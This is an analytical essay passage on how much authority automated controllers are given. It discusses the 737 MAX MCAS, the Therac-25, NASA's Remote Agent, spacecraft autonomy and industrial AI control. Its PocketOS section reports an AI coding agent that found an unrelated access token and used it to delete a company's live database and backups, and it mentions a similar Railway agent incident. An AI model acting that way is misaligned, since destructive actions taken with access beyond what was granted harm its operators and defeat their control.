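The most dangerous feature of MCAS was that it could activate repeatedly. Pilots could stop or reverse it with switches on the control wheel that move the stabilizer electrically. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack, MCAS started again five seconds later. A brief tap on the switch could therefore lead to nine more seconds of nose-down movement. Each command moved the stabilizer from its current position, so the 2.5-degree limit applied to each movement but not to the total. On the cockpit's trim scale, where a unit is about one degree, level flight is at around 5 and full nose-down is at 0, so two full movements with only a tap between them would take the stabilizer from level flight to full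 nose-down. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two uncorrected activations, the control column became too heavy to move.

MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. These sensors are small vanes on the outside of the fuselage. The House committee cites Bloomberg's count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds or ground equipment damaged a sensor on a US aircraft.

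Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for the KC-46, a military refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, by a limited amount. Pilots could turn it off by pulling back on the stick.

### A safety rating that relied on the pilots

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". The rating assumed that pilots would respond promptly and correctly, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents. Because the rating determined how much protection the design needed, this assumption led Boeing to accept a single sensor. In *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (2021), Hampton and Daniels point out that a single device can usually meet the reliability target for a major hazard, and that the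 rating didn't require a detailed analysis of each component's failures.

This design relied heavily on the pilots. Suppose a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, and the aircraft crashes if the crew respond wrongly. To keep such crashes below one in a billion flight hours, crews would have to respond correctly to more than 9,999 of every 10,000 false readings.

Boeing had evidence that crews would not handle a runaway stabilizer well. In a simulator in 2012, one test pilot, with a colleague's help, dealt with one in about four seconds, the response time assumed in FAA guidance. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor, and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked whether Boeing should raise the rating on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

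The test took place in a tightening turn, unlike either crash, and one slow pilot out of two is very weak evidence of how common slow reactions are. The true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%, but even 1% would be a hundred times the one in 10,000 that the design could tolerate.

Boeing repeated this result in internal documents six times between 2015 and 2018, and the House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA about it. The programme's chief engineer, Michael Teal, approved MCAS without knowing about the ten-second reaction, the system's reliance on a single sensor or its ability to activate repeatedly.

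The simulator tests were also easier than a real failure because the pilots had to deal only with a moving stabilizer. The NTSB found that Boeing had never simulated the sensor fault. On the accident flights, this fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

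Accounts differ on whether Boeing repeated the tests after the 2016 change. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator and kept the same rating. Hampton and Daniels write that Boeing did no further tests of this kind, because it considered the hazards less serious at low speeds. The NTSB is probably the better source because it reviewed parts of Boeing's safety analysis. However, much of its information came from Boeing. The difference matters little because neither account describes a test with a faulty sensor.

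Boeing's engineers raised other good questions. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, a test pilot noticed that MCAS was countering attempts to trim the aircraft. An engineer replied that a pilot might "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but didn't think this was a safety issue. Another engineer wrote, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor was faulty. Participants in a meeting that month decided that no redesign was necessary.

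The committee's Democratic staff chose these emails from about 600,000 pages of records, and any large project produces some worries that later look prophetic. But these emails described quite precisely what would happen on both flights.

The FAA didn't fully understand the new version either. About three hours after the programme's heads approved it, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official who agreed didn't know about the change, and the committee couldn't determine whether the technical pilot did. Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA that MCAS now worked at low speeds, but an international team of regulators found that the certification plans and some safety documents didn't describe the expansion.

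### The two flights and the dispute about the pilots

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew used the cutout switches, trimmed the stabilizer by hand and landed safely. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes but did not fully correct the last few movements.

One of the two crews had coped with the fault, on the earlier flight, and the FAA concluded from this that an average crew could work out the problem. Nine days after the crash, it ordered pilots to use a revised runaway stabilizer procedure, so the aircraft's safety still depended on the crew.

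The Ethiopian Airlines crew did use the cutout switches. These stopped the motor, so MCAS could no longer move the stabilizer, but they didn't undo the movement it had already made. By then the stabilizer was at 2.3 units and the aircraft was flying at over 300 knots. To return the stabilizer to its level-flight setting, the crew would have had to turn a wheel by hand about 40 times. Hampton and Daniels explain that the force of the air made the wheel impossible to turn. The crew appear to have switched the motor back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed.

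Investigators disagreed about the pilots' part in this crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the final Ethiopian report, released in December 2022, left out problems with the pilots' performance. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, said the report ignored or suppressed flight recorder information. They also thought a bird had hit the sensor, whereas the Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault.

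AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* quotes people on both sides of the dispute. Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, accepted that Boeing bore responsibility but thought the Ethiopian report was an attempt to hide clear deficiencies of the crew and the airline. Javier de Luis, an MIT professor whose sister died on the flight, feared that the dispute would create doubt about the primary cause.

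Both concerns are reasonable. Airlines need to know what the crew did wrong so they can train other pilots. But pilot errors don't excuse a design whose safety rating assumed that pilots would respond correctly. Why the sensor failed matters even less to the designer. A single faulty sensor should not have been able to cause a crash, whether the fault came from a bird strike, an electrical problem or, as on the Lion Air flight, bad calibration.

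### The redesign of MCAS

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. Boeing had added three limits to MCAS:

- It compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It activates only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack, even if the pilots use their trim switches.
- It stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone.

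MCAS can still move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so the first limit alone would have prevented MCAS from activating on either. If both sensors were wrong by the same amount, the other two limits should still leave the pilots in control.

MCAS can simply turn off when the sensors disagree, because airliners rarely enter the conditions where they need it. But other systems on the aircraft use the same readings, and the European and Canadian regulators asked for a third source to settle disagreements. This source could be an estimate calculated from other instruments.

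The FAA also required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly the crew carry out a procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system. When Boeing and the FAA reviewed the rest of the system, they found an extremely unlikely computer fault that also needed a timely response from the pilots. They would probably have missed it if they had looked only for what caused the crashes. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and shuts down erroneous stabilizer commands.

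### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, killing at least three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation is the standard account.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, it used a weak beam and spread it out with magnets. For X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, which produced the X-rays, and a filter then spread them evenly. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the machine fired the strong beam without the target in place, the beam would hit the patient directly.

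The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of which came from its earlier machines. This gave the program more authority because less hardware could block a bad command.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis explicitly excluded software errors. It assumed that testing had reduced them, and that computer errors came from faulty hardware or random disturbances. Its fault tree gave the computer a four in a billion chance of selecting the wrong mode and a one in 100 billion chance of selecting the wrong energy. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number.

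Such figures might be plausible for random disturbances alone, but no hospital could have checked them. If the chance of an error was four in a billion per treatment, confirming it with 95% confidence would have taken 750 million treatments without an error. Eleven machines, each treating 30 patients a day for 250 days a year, would need about 9,000 years to deliver that many treatments.

One of the software errors appeared at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. An operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The program registered only part of the correction, leaving the beam at X-ray strength with the turntable in the position for electrons. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in a small area, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment.

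The operator had little chance to intervene. The machine stopped, showing an obscure error code and a dose lower than prescribed. Used to harmless faults, the operator pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again. The camera in the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Three weeks later, a second patient at the clinic received a fatal overdose from the same error.

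The overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. A counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass, and whenever it did, the program skipped a check on the turntable's position. Fixing the Tyler error would not have prevented this overdose, but an interlock that blocked the strong beam unless the target was in place would have prevented both.

The evidence for this is unusually good because the Therac-20's software also contained the Tyler error. At the University of Chicago, new students sometimes entered and edited treatment settings in odd ways, and their Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, at times three times a week. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, a physicist there traced the trips to the same error. The students had triggered it repeatedly without overdosing anyone, because the hardware shut the machine down. The comparison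 is imperfect because the two machines also differed in other ways.

Like the FAA after the Lion Air crash, AECL at first kept the assumption that had failed. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, so they changed how the machine read the switch and claimed this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed. AECL eventually agreed to add a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam after a single bad pulse, independently of the software, and an interlock to ensure the target was in place for X-rays.

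### An AI agent deletes a company's database

Boeing and AECL decided how much their software could do. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, didn't realise it had given an AI agent the power to delete the company's live database.

In April 2026, PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, and the command deleted the live database.

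In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have stopped it. The command also deleted the backups, which were stored on the same volume. The newest backup stored elsewhere was three months old.

The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes Crane as saying that PocketOS created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also gave full access to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands. Crane says Railway gave no warning of this.

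Railway confirmed that customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but that a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains that the API had always carried out any authenticated user's command at once, and that customers' automated scripts relied on this. That design was reasonable for scripts, which delete a volume only if a person has written that instruction in advance, but an agent can come up with the command itself seconds before sending it.

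PocketOS could not have undone the deletion itself and was fortunate that Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway has extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, while Abdelwahab says Railway already had safeguards and that the agent bypassed them by using an old endpoint. Both have an interest in how the story is told, but they agree that the agent found a long-lived token and that the deletion took effect immediately. PocketOS also made the damage worse by keeping its backups with the original data.

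Crane emphasizes a written "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, as are other explanations that language models write. But if the agent did have these rules, they clearly did not limit its authority.

Another Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported a similar problem in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a short post on Railway's support forum. The customer wrote that they had asked Railway's built-in AI agent to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted the database, set up a new one and replaced the data disk, which held about 400 MB of backups, with an empty one. The customer later marked the case as solved, but the post doesn't say whether the data came back. One customer's brief account is much weaker evidence than the PocketOS case, which both the customer and the host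 described.

But it does show a gap in the 48-hour delay. A company will usually notice within minutes that its live database is gone, but may not notice a missing backup until it needs one. Companies can protect backups better by keeping them in a separate account whose password the agent can't find.

### Comparing the three cases

| Case | Who raised the authority | Assumption that nobody revisited | Limit that would have contained the error |
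|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Boeing's programme heads, who approved larger movements at low speed | Pilots will respond correctly within seconds | A cap on the stabilizer's total movement |
| Therac-25 | AECL, which left out hardware interlocks | Software that worked on earlier machines is safe | An interlock that blocks the strong beam unless the target is in place |
| PocketOS | Nobody on purpose; Railway issued a token with full access, and PocketOS left it where the agent could find it | Anyone who sends a delete command means it | A token that can only manage domains, or a delay before deletion |

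In each case, the company responsible for the system already used a suitable limit elsewhere. Boeing had restricted MCAS on the KC-46, AECL had put interlocks on the Therac-20, and Railway delayed deletions made through its website. All three companies therefore knew how to build the protection and had thought it worth having at least once.

Like Ariane 5's engineers, the designers of MCAS, Therac and Railway's API failed to reconsider something that had stayed the same while its surroundings changed. The expected pilot response didn't change when MCAS gained authority. The old Therac software had been safe enough behind interlocks, and Railway's API had suited scripts. A review that covers only the new parts of a design would miss all three problems.

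Some limits are unnecessary, but checking takes little effort. Before releasing a product, its designers could list the limits on the most similar earlier product and explain in writing why each one they left out is no longer needed. At AECL, somebody would have had to explain why the Therac-25 could do without the Therac-20's interlocks, and the claim that software made them unnecessary would have been an obvious one for a reviewer to question.

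## The operating record of autonomous controllers

In the 737 MAX, Therac-25 and PocketOS cases, a program had gained authority before it did harm. NASA's engineers, by contrast, cut the authority of their Remote Agent software several times before its flight. Remote Agent, an AI system, ran the Deep Space 1 probe for parts of one week in May 1999, and it did no damage when it failed.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

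Engineers usually command a spacecraft with a list of timed instructions, such as turning a thruster on at a set moment and off 2.3 seconds later. The Remote Agent software instead accepted goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000, *Remote Agent Experiment*). A planner turned the goals into a schedule. A second program, the executive, broke the schedule into commands and sent them. A third compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to diagnose faults and suggest repairs.

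According to *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, by Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, NASA originally meant Remote Agent to have full control for the whole mission. In March 1997 the project adopted flight software from the Mars Pathfinder mission and reduced Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days. In March 1999 it cut the planned thrusting from four days to 12 hours and, because of concerns about temperature, told the team that Remote Agent must not switch the camera off after each use. Then an unrelated fault sent the probe into safe mode days before the test, leaving the team one week for the experiment instead of three.

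By then Remote Agent could command the ion engine, the camera, the navigation and pointing systems and some power switches. It could plan only turns that kept the solar panels facing the Sun. If it took too long to fix a fault, the probe's ordinary fault protection would shut it down and deal with the fault itself. Engineers on Earth could also stop it, but the probe was 122 million km away, and a signal took 13.5 minutes to get there and back (Rayman 1999, *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*).

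Reductions in a controller's authority need testing like any other change, and the last round of cuts made Remote Agent harder to test. The six-day plan had spare time between activities, but the two-day plan packed them closely together, and the planner sometimes ran out of time before it found a workable schedule. Formal testing had already finished. Remote Agent might have needed a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in those two days, so the team picked 88 test cases around the times when the plan's structure would change. These tests exposed two new bugs, and the team estimated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of possible start times, or roughly 860 of those seconds.

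Remote Agent took over on Monday, 17 May. The team had arranged a simulated failure in which the camera wouldn't turn off. Remote Agent tried several times to turn it off, without success, and then made a new plan that allowed for the extra power the camera was using. It then photographed asteroids for navigation and started the ion engine.

The executive should have stopped the engine on Tuesday morning, but it never sent the command. Two of its parts were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. The programmers had left out a lock that would have kept the parts from interfering, so the outcome depended on which one reached a certain point first. The two had raced to that point thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. If there were 3,000 such races, the chance of a deadlock in each could still have been one in 1,000, by the rule of three for tests with no failures.

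The engine was too weak to do much harm. It pushed with less than a tenth of a newton on a probe of nearly half a tonne, so ten unwanted hours at full thrust would have changed the probe's speed by only about 7 m/s, and a later burn could have corrected that. Rayman reports that when Remote Agent turned the engine on, it also sent a back-up command to turn it off, which eventually shut the engine down. This command worked like the timer on the supply craft's thrusters in the earlier example, except that Remote Agent had to set it, and a program with a different bug might have failed to set it.

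Engineers wrote a patch, but the project's managers wouldn't send it to the probe because nobody had tested it enough. The team instead designed a new six-hour experiment in about ten hours, reasoning that the deadlock was unlikely to recur in so short a time. The experiment ran on Friday without deadlocking, although a lost message left Remote Agent with incorrect information about the engine's state. Remote Agent met all its test objectives, as Bernard and colleagues report, but these were to show that each function worked at least once, so meeting them couldn't establish that it would work for a whole mission.

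The deadlock is more frustrating because researchers had already found one like it. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes checking part of an early version with a model checker, a tool that explores the orders in which events can happen. The model checker found five timing errors that the developers agreed testing would have missed. According to *Model Checking Programs*, a programmer later repeated one of these errors in a neighbouring module, causing the deadlock in flight.

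Managers remained wary. NASA let another AI planner, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, run the Earth Observing-1 satellite only after the satellite had completed its main mission. Freed and colleagues think that long use by many different people is probably the best reason to trust complex software, but software that managers don't trust never gets that use. Trying it first on a satellite that has finished its main mission is a sensible solution, because a failure there would do little harm.

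### Spacecraft in 2025 and 2026

The table shows how much authority several recent systems have, or will have.

| System | What it can command | What checks it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, planning routes for the Perseverance rover | Nothing directly | Engineers, a simulated rover, and the real rover's hazard avoidance | Engineers, before they send the plan |
| Perseverance's own driving software | The wheels | Its hazard checks and limits set by the drivers | The rover, by stopping; people, many minutes later |
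| Starlink collision avoidance | A weak ion engine on each satellite | Tracking data and a risk threshold | SpaceX's controllers |
| InnoCube's learned controller | Reaction wheels | A monitor that could cut off its commands | Engineers, while the satellite was in radio range |
| Hera | Thrusters and pointing | Collision checks and fault-recovery software | Controllers on Earth, at least 21 minutes after a problem |
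| AstroForge's Autonomy-1, planned for 2027 | The whole mission after separation | Its own software | Nobody, if it flies as planned |

Perseverance has the longest record of these deep-space systems. Loupia (2026) reports in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that it now makes nearly all its drives without direct human control. By 11 October 2026 it had driven more than 45 km, the most of any vehicle on another world, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). Drivers on Earth choose the destination, and the rover photographs the ground ahead and picks a path around the rocks. A rover is well suited to this kind of control because it moves at about 4 cm a second and can nearly always stop and wait if it detects something it can't classify. It could still get permanently stuck in sand, as the older rover Spirit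 did in 2009.

Since late 2023 the rover has also been able to reschedule its own tasks. People still choose the tasks, and a program called the On Board Planner makes scheduling decisions on the spot to waste less time and energy (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). With a fixed timetable, engineers have to leave extra time in case tasks run long, and the rover sits idle when that time isn't needed. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%. That gain is large compared with the risk, since the planner's mistakes should mostly waste a few hours of science.

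The "first AI-planned drive" on Mars got more attention, though the AI had less authority. In December 2025 JPL's engineers had Claude study images taken from orbit and write a route through a field of rocks. They ran the commands through a simulated rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. According to *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Its own software chose the track between Claude's waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* correctly says that Claude wrote the commands, but its role was advisory, and the engineers, the simulation and the rover's hazard avoidance could each have stopped a bad route.

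#### Starlink

SpaceX's Starlink satellites have used their authority far more often than any other system in the table. They receive predictions of close approaches from the ground, and each can decide to move out of the way. SpaceX's reports to the US communications regulator add up to about 300,000 such manoeuvres in 2025. The satellites move when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds about 3 in 10 million, whereas many other operators wait until it reaches 1 in 10,000.

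The 300,000 manoeuvres are an impressive amount of routine use, but most of them must have been unnecessary. If every encounter had been exactly at the threshold, the satellites would have prevented 0.09 of a collision in total. The true figure is higher because some encounters were more dangerous than that. Unnecessary manoeuvres do very little harm, since each one uses only a small amount of propellant, so a satellite can tolerate being wrong nearly every time.

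Human oversight has sometimes been the less reliable part of the system. In September 2019, when Starlink was new, ESA had to move its Aeolus satellite to avoid a possible collision with a Starlink satellite. SpaceX said a bug in its paging system had kept the on-call engineer from seeing messages about the rising collision risk.

Automatic avoidance depends on knowing where everything else is. In December 2025 a satellite newly launched on a Chinese rocket passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, and Michael Nicolls of SpaceX complained that nobody had coordinated with the company beforehand. Two satellites can also move into each other's path if both try to dodge. To avoid this, NASA and SpaceX agreed in 2021 that the Starlink satellite would move and NASA's would stay on course.

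#### InnoCube and Hera

On 30 October 2025, InnoCube, the small satellite whose slow reaction wheels were discussed earlier, first turned itself under a learned controller, a neural network. It was a gentle first test. The manoeuvre took place during a nine-minute pass over the ground station, so engineers at the University of Würzburg were in contact with the satellite, and they had other software to point it if the controller failed.

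Much more is at stake with Hera, a European probe now studying the asteroids Didymos and Dimorphos. ESA was cautious at first. In about 2019, ESA's *Self-driving spacecraft set for planetary defence expedition* explained that people on the ground could operate the whole mission by hand, and that Hera would try flying itself only after achieving its main objectives, when "higher risks can be taken".

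Hera launched in October 2024 without its full fault-recovery software, because missing the launch date would have meant a two-year delay and a much longer journey. ESA's *Cruise control* (2026) compares this to walking a high wire without a safety line. Controllers watched the probe closely until the software was ready. They rehearsed its autonomous functions on the ground for 50 days over more than a year and a half, and uploaded the resulting software in July 2026. The probe can now keep its camera on an asteroid as its path changes, and fly away if it detects a risk of collision.

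ESA then brought full autonomy forward by several months, to the start of the work around the asteroids. GMV, which led the development of Hera's guidance system, attributes the decision to two tests made on the way. In one, a few days after launch, the probe pointed itself at Earth, and in the other it tracked features on Mars. GMV has an interest in this account, but ESA would not have risked its probe to please a supplier. The tests showed that the camera and the pointing software worked together, but neither required Hera to steer around a small, dark asteroid. According to ESA's *Deep space first*, Hera has since fired its thrusters to change course with no supervision from Earth, which no European deep-space mission had done before.

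ESA has good reason to give Hera this authority, because the probe is about 193 million km away and more than 21 minutes pass between a problem and the earliest possible response. ESA plans to bring Hera within 200 metres of the smaller asteroid. If Hera drifted towards it from that distance at 10 cm a second, it would hit the asteroid in 33 minutes, and controllers who were already watching would have about 12 minutes to understand the problem and act. At 20 cm a second, their command would arrive after the crash. Hera's escape is also simple because the space away from the asteroids is mostly empty, so it doesn't need the delicate backup that a docking craft needs.

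ESA is stricter with outside experiments. It has invited others to run their own autonomy software on Hera, but only in a "protected 'sandbox' environment", separate from the systems that keep the probe flying.

#### AstroForge

The asteroid-mining company AstroForge plans to launch a probe called Autonomy-1 in 2027 that will complete its mission without any commands from Earth after it separates from the rocket (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*).

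AstroForge's only asteroid probe so far, Odin, failed about a day after its launch in February 2025. Aerospace America attributes the loss to a communications failure, while isstracker.pl's *AstroForge completes DeepSpace-2 spacecraft*, a weaker source, reports that the solar panels didn't deploy properly. The difference matters because a probe that needs no commands can survive a broken radio link, but one whose panels stay folded needs either a workaround from Earth or a design that tolerates the failure. AstroForge seems to have learned this, since it designed its next probe, DeepSpace-2, to get some power even with its panels folded.

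Nobody will be hurt if Autonomy-1 fails, and DeepSpace-2 costs only about $10 million, so AstroForge can reasonably take risks that ESA wouldn't. But it would be odd to switch off the ability to send commands just to prove a point, because a probe can fly a whole mission without help even if its engineers are able to intervene.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Starlink and Hera have authority over weak engines for long periods, whereas the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has nearly full authority over a fighter aircraft, but only for a few seconds. It is designed to protect pilots who have passed out, become disoriented or lost track of the ground. By the Air Force's count, flying a working aircraft into the ground had caused about three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

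The system works as follows:

1. It finds the aircraft's position on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, at about five times the force of gravity.
3. If that path is about to touch the terrain and the pilot still hasn't reacted, it performs the manoeuvre.
4. It gives control back once the aircraft is clear.

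This is run-time assurance with a person as the complex controller. The pilot can override the system at any time with the stick or a switch. Its designers aimed, in order of priority, to do no harm, to stay out of the pilot's way, and to avoid collisions. They put avoiding collisions last, even though it is the system's purpose, because pilots would probably have turned the system off after a single needless pull-up. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment at which it can still avoid a collision.

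The Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to F-16s in 2014. By the mid-2020s, it had saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to the published count. In a 2016 case that the Air Force made public, a student passed out in a hard turn over Arizona and the aircraft went into a steep dive. The instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up before the student was fully awake.

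That case is strong evidence, because an unconscious pilot can't pull up. Other saves are less certain, since a disoriented pilot might have noticed the ground a moment later. But even if the system made no difference in half the cases, it has saved about six lives, and no other controller described here has such a direct record of preventing deaths.

The system achieved this record while doing a very narrow job. It needs to know where the ground is and how the aircraft climbs, both of which engineers can specify and test, and it never has to decide where to fly. A wrong pull-up at high altitude wastes a few seconds and annoys the pilot, but the same five-g manoeuvre could break up a formation or cause a collision with another aircraft. Although the public hears about the saves, a low rate of false alarms matters as much as the number of saves.

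### AI in cooling, power and water

Companies often describe their AI as "controlling" a plant when it only makes suggestions. An AI in direct control keeps changing the plant's settings when no operators are present, whereas the settings stay as they are if the AI only gives advice.

Google has done both. In 2016 it began using neural networks to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres. The staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so in 2018 Google let the AI make the changes itself. It described the arrangement in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, the system:

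1. collects readings from thousands of sensors;
2. predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature;
3. discards any that break the safety constraints or whose effects it is too unsure about;
4. sends the best remaining settings to the data centre, where the local control system checks them again against its own limits before using them.

If the AI controlling Google's cooling equipment breaks a constraint or loses contact, the local system goes back to ordinary rules. Operators can also turn the AI off at any time. Google kept it within a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed and accepted smaller savings. Within months, it was saving an average of about 30% of the energy used for cooling.

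The local check is the best part of this design. It comes close to a strict authority limit, since the AI runs elsewhere and can't change it. Cooling also tolerates errors fairly well, because a large building takes minutes to warm up, which gives the fallback time to work, and operators can replace an overheated server. The 30% figure comes from Google, which owned both the AI and the data centres. DeepMind, its AI laboratory, later tried a similar method in two commercial buildings and reported savings of about 9% and 13%, which are probably better estimates for an ordinary building that is already well run.

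Power grids tolerate less error, and the published evidence is closer to a record of advice than of control. In 2019 engineers installed a machine-learning program in the control centre of the Chinese province of Jiangsu to work out settings that would keep voltages within limits and reduce losses. It received new data on the state of the grid every five minutes and produced settings in less than a second. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-Time Power Grid Operation and Control* (2020) reports good results, but the tests calculated the effects of those settings on recorded states of the real grid. The results show that the settings were good for those states, but not what would happen if the program acted on the grid for a year, with each action changing the next state it received. Relays and conventional controllers still provide most of the fast automatic control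 on grids, and they act too quickly for a person to approve each action.

The sewer system in South Bend, Indiana, is a well-documented case of direct control by an older kind of AI. The sewers carry both rainwater and sewage, and they used to overflow into the St. Joseph River during storms. The city installed more than 100 sensors from 2008 and added automatic valves in 2012. Small programs control the valves by trading spare pipe capacity as in a market, so that a nearly full pipe can get room in a trunk sewer that has some. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Smart Data Infrastructure for Wet Weather Control and Decision Support* (2018) reports that the volume of overflow fell by about 70% between 2008 and 2014, or roughly a billion gallons a year.

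Some of that improvement came before the valves became automatic, when staff used the sensors to find blockages, and rainfall varies from year to year, so the AI's own share could be much less than 70%. The valves' authority is also naturally limited, because they only control where the water waits. A bad decision would make the sewers overflow as they did before 2012, or in the worst case back up into streets and basements. The dosing agent in the earlier water plant example would need much stronger limits because it adds chemicals to drinking water.

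### The case for giving controllers more authority

In some emergencies, people can't act in time. In the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed less than half a minute after the first large losses of generation. A pilot who has passed out can't act at all, and controllers on Earth can't intervene during a Mars landing. If machines have no authority in these cases, nobody can respond. I think this is a decisive argument for some kind of automatic control, though a simple relay may be enough.

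Satellite fleets are a fairly weak argument for autonomous control at their current size. Starlink's 300,000 manoeuvres in a year average one every 105 seconds. If a person spent half an hour on each, the work would take about 75 full-time staff, which SpaceX could afford. But the number of close approaches rises with roughly the square of the number of satellites sharing the same orbits, so a fleet ten times as large would need about 7,500 people, who would also make mistakes.

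Even when nothing goes wrong, a spacecraft that stops to contact Earth whenever conditions differ from its plan may also lose days of work. NASA makes a related case for AstroNav, a navigation system it plans to test on a mission to lunar orbit in late 2027. Deep-space missions depend on large teams and near-constant contact with ground stations, and the radio networks are getting crowded. There will be fewer probes if each new one needs its own share of staff and radio time.

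*Trusted Autonomy for Space Flight Systems*, an earlier draft by Freed and colleagues, adds the economic argument that a half-automated system can cost more than either a manual or a fully automated one, because it means paying for the software, the staff, and the equipment that connects them. The big savings come only when operators are no longer needed. This is probably true, and it should worry anyone who relies on human override, since it gives managers a reason to remove the override in one step. Freed and colleagues also expect reliable automation to let designers reduce safety margins. That would give up the safety gained from automation, and if the automation turned out to be less reliable than the designers thought, there would be less margin to absorb the error.

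The successful systems each had strong authority over one kind of action. The Air Force's system can pull the aircraft up, Starlink's satellites can dodge, and Hera can fly away. In each case, delay was clearly dangerous and the action itself was usually harmless. Their success does not support giving one program control of everything on board.

### Limits of the record

Engineers gave these controllers authority where they expected them to succeed. NASA tried its planner on a satellite that had finished its main work, Google started with cooling, and Würzburg's satellite could tumble without coming to harm. These were good choices, but they make the success rate weak evidence of how the controllers would perform in harder jobs.

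Many of the safeguards have also rarely been needed. InnoCube never needed its fallback, so its good record is evidence about its controller but provides little evidence about the fallback. Hera has only begun to manoeuvre autonomously, and even 100 unsupervised manoeuvres without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3%.

Failures are also easier to hide than successes. Starfish Space and Impulse Space flew a mission called Remora, in which one spacecraft approached another using a single camera and no human control. Bergin (2025), in *Starfish Space announce Autonomous Rendezvous and Proximity mission success with Impulse Space*, reports that the companies hadn't told the public about the mission beforehand. This wasn't improper, but if the approach had failed, they might never have mentioned it. Suppose 15 of 20 such demonstrations succeed, and companies announce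 all 15 successes and only one of the five failures. The public would see a success rate of 94% (15 of 16) when the true rate was 75%.

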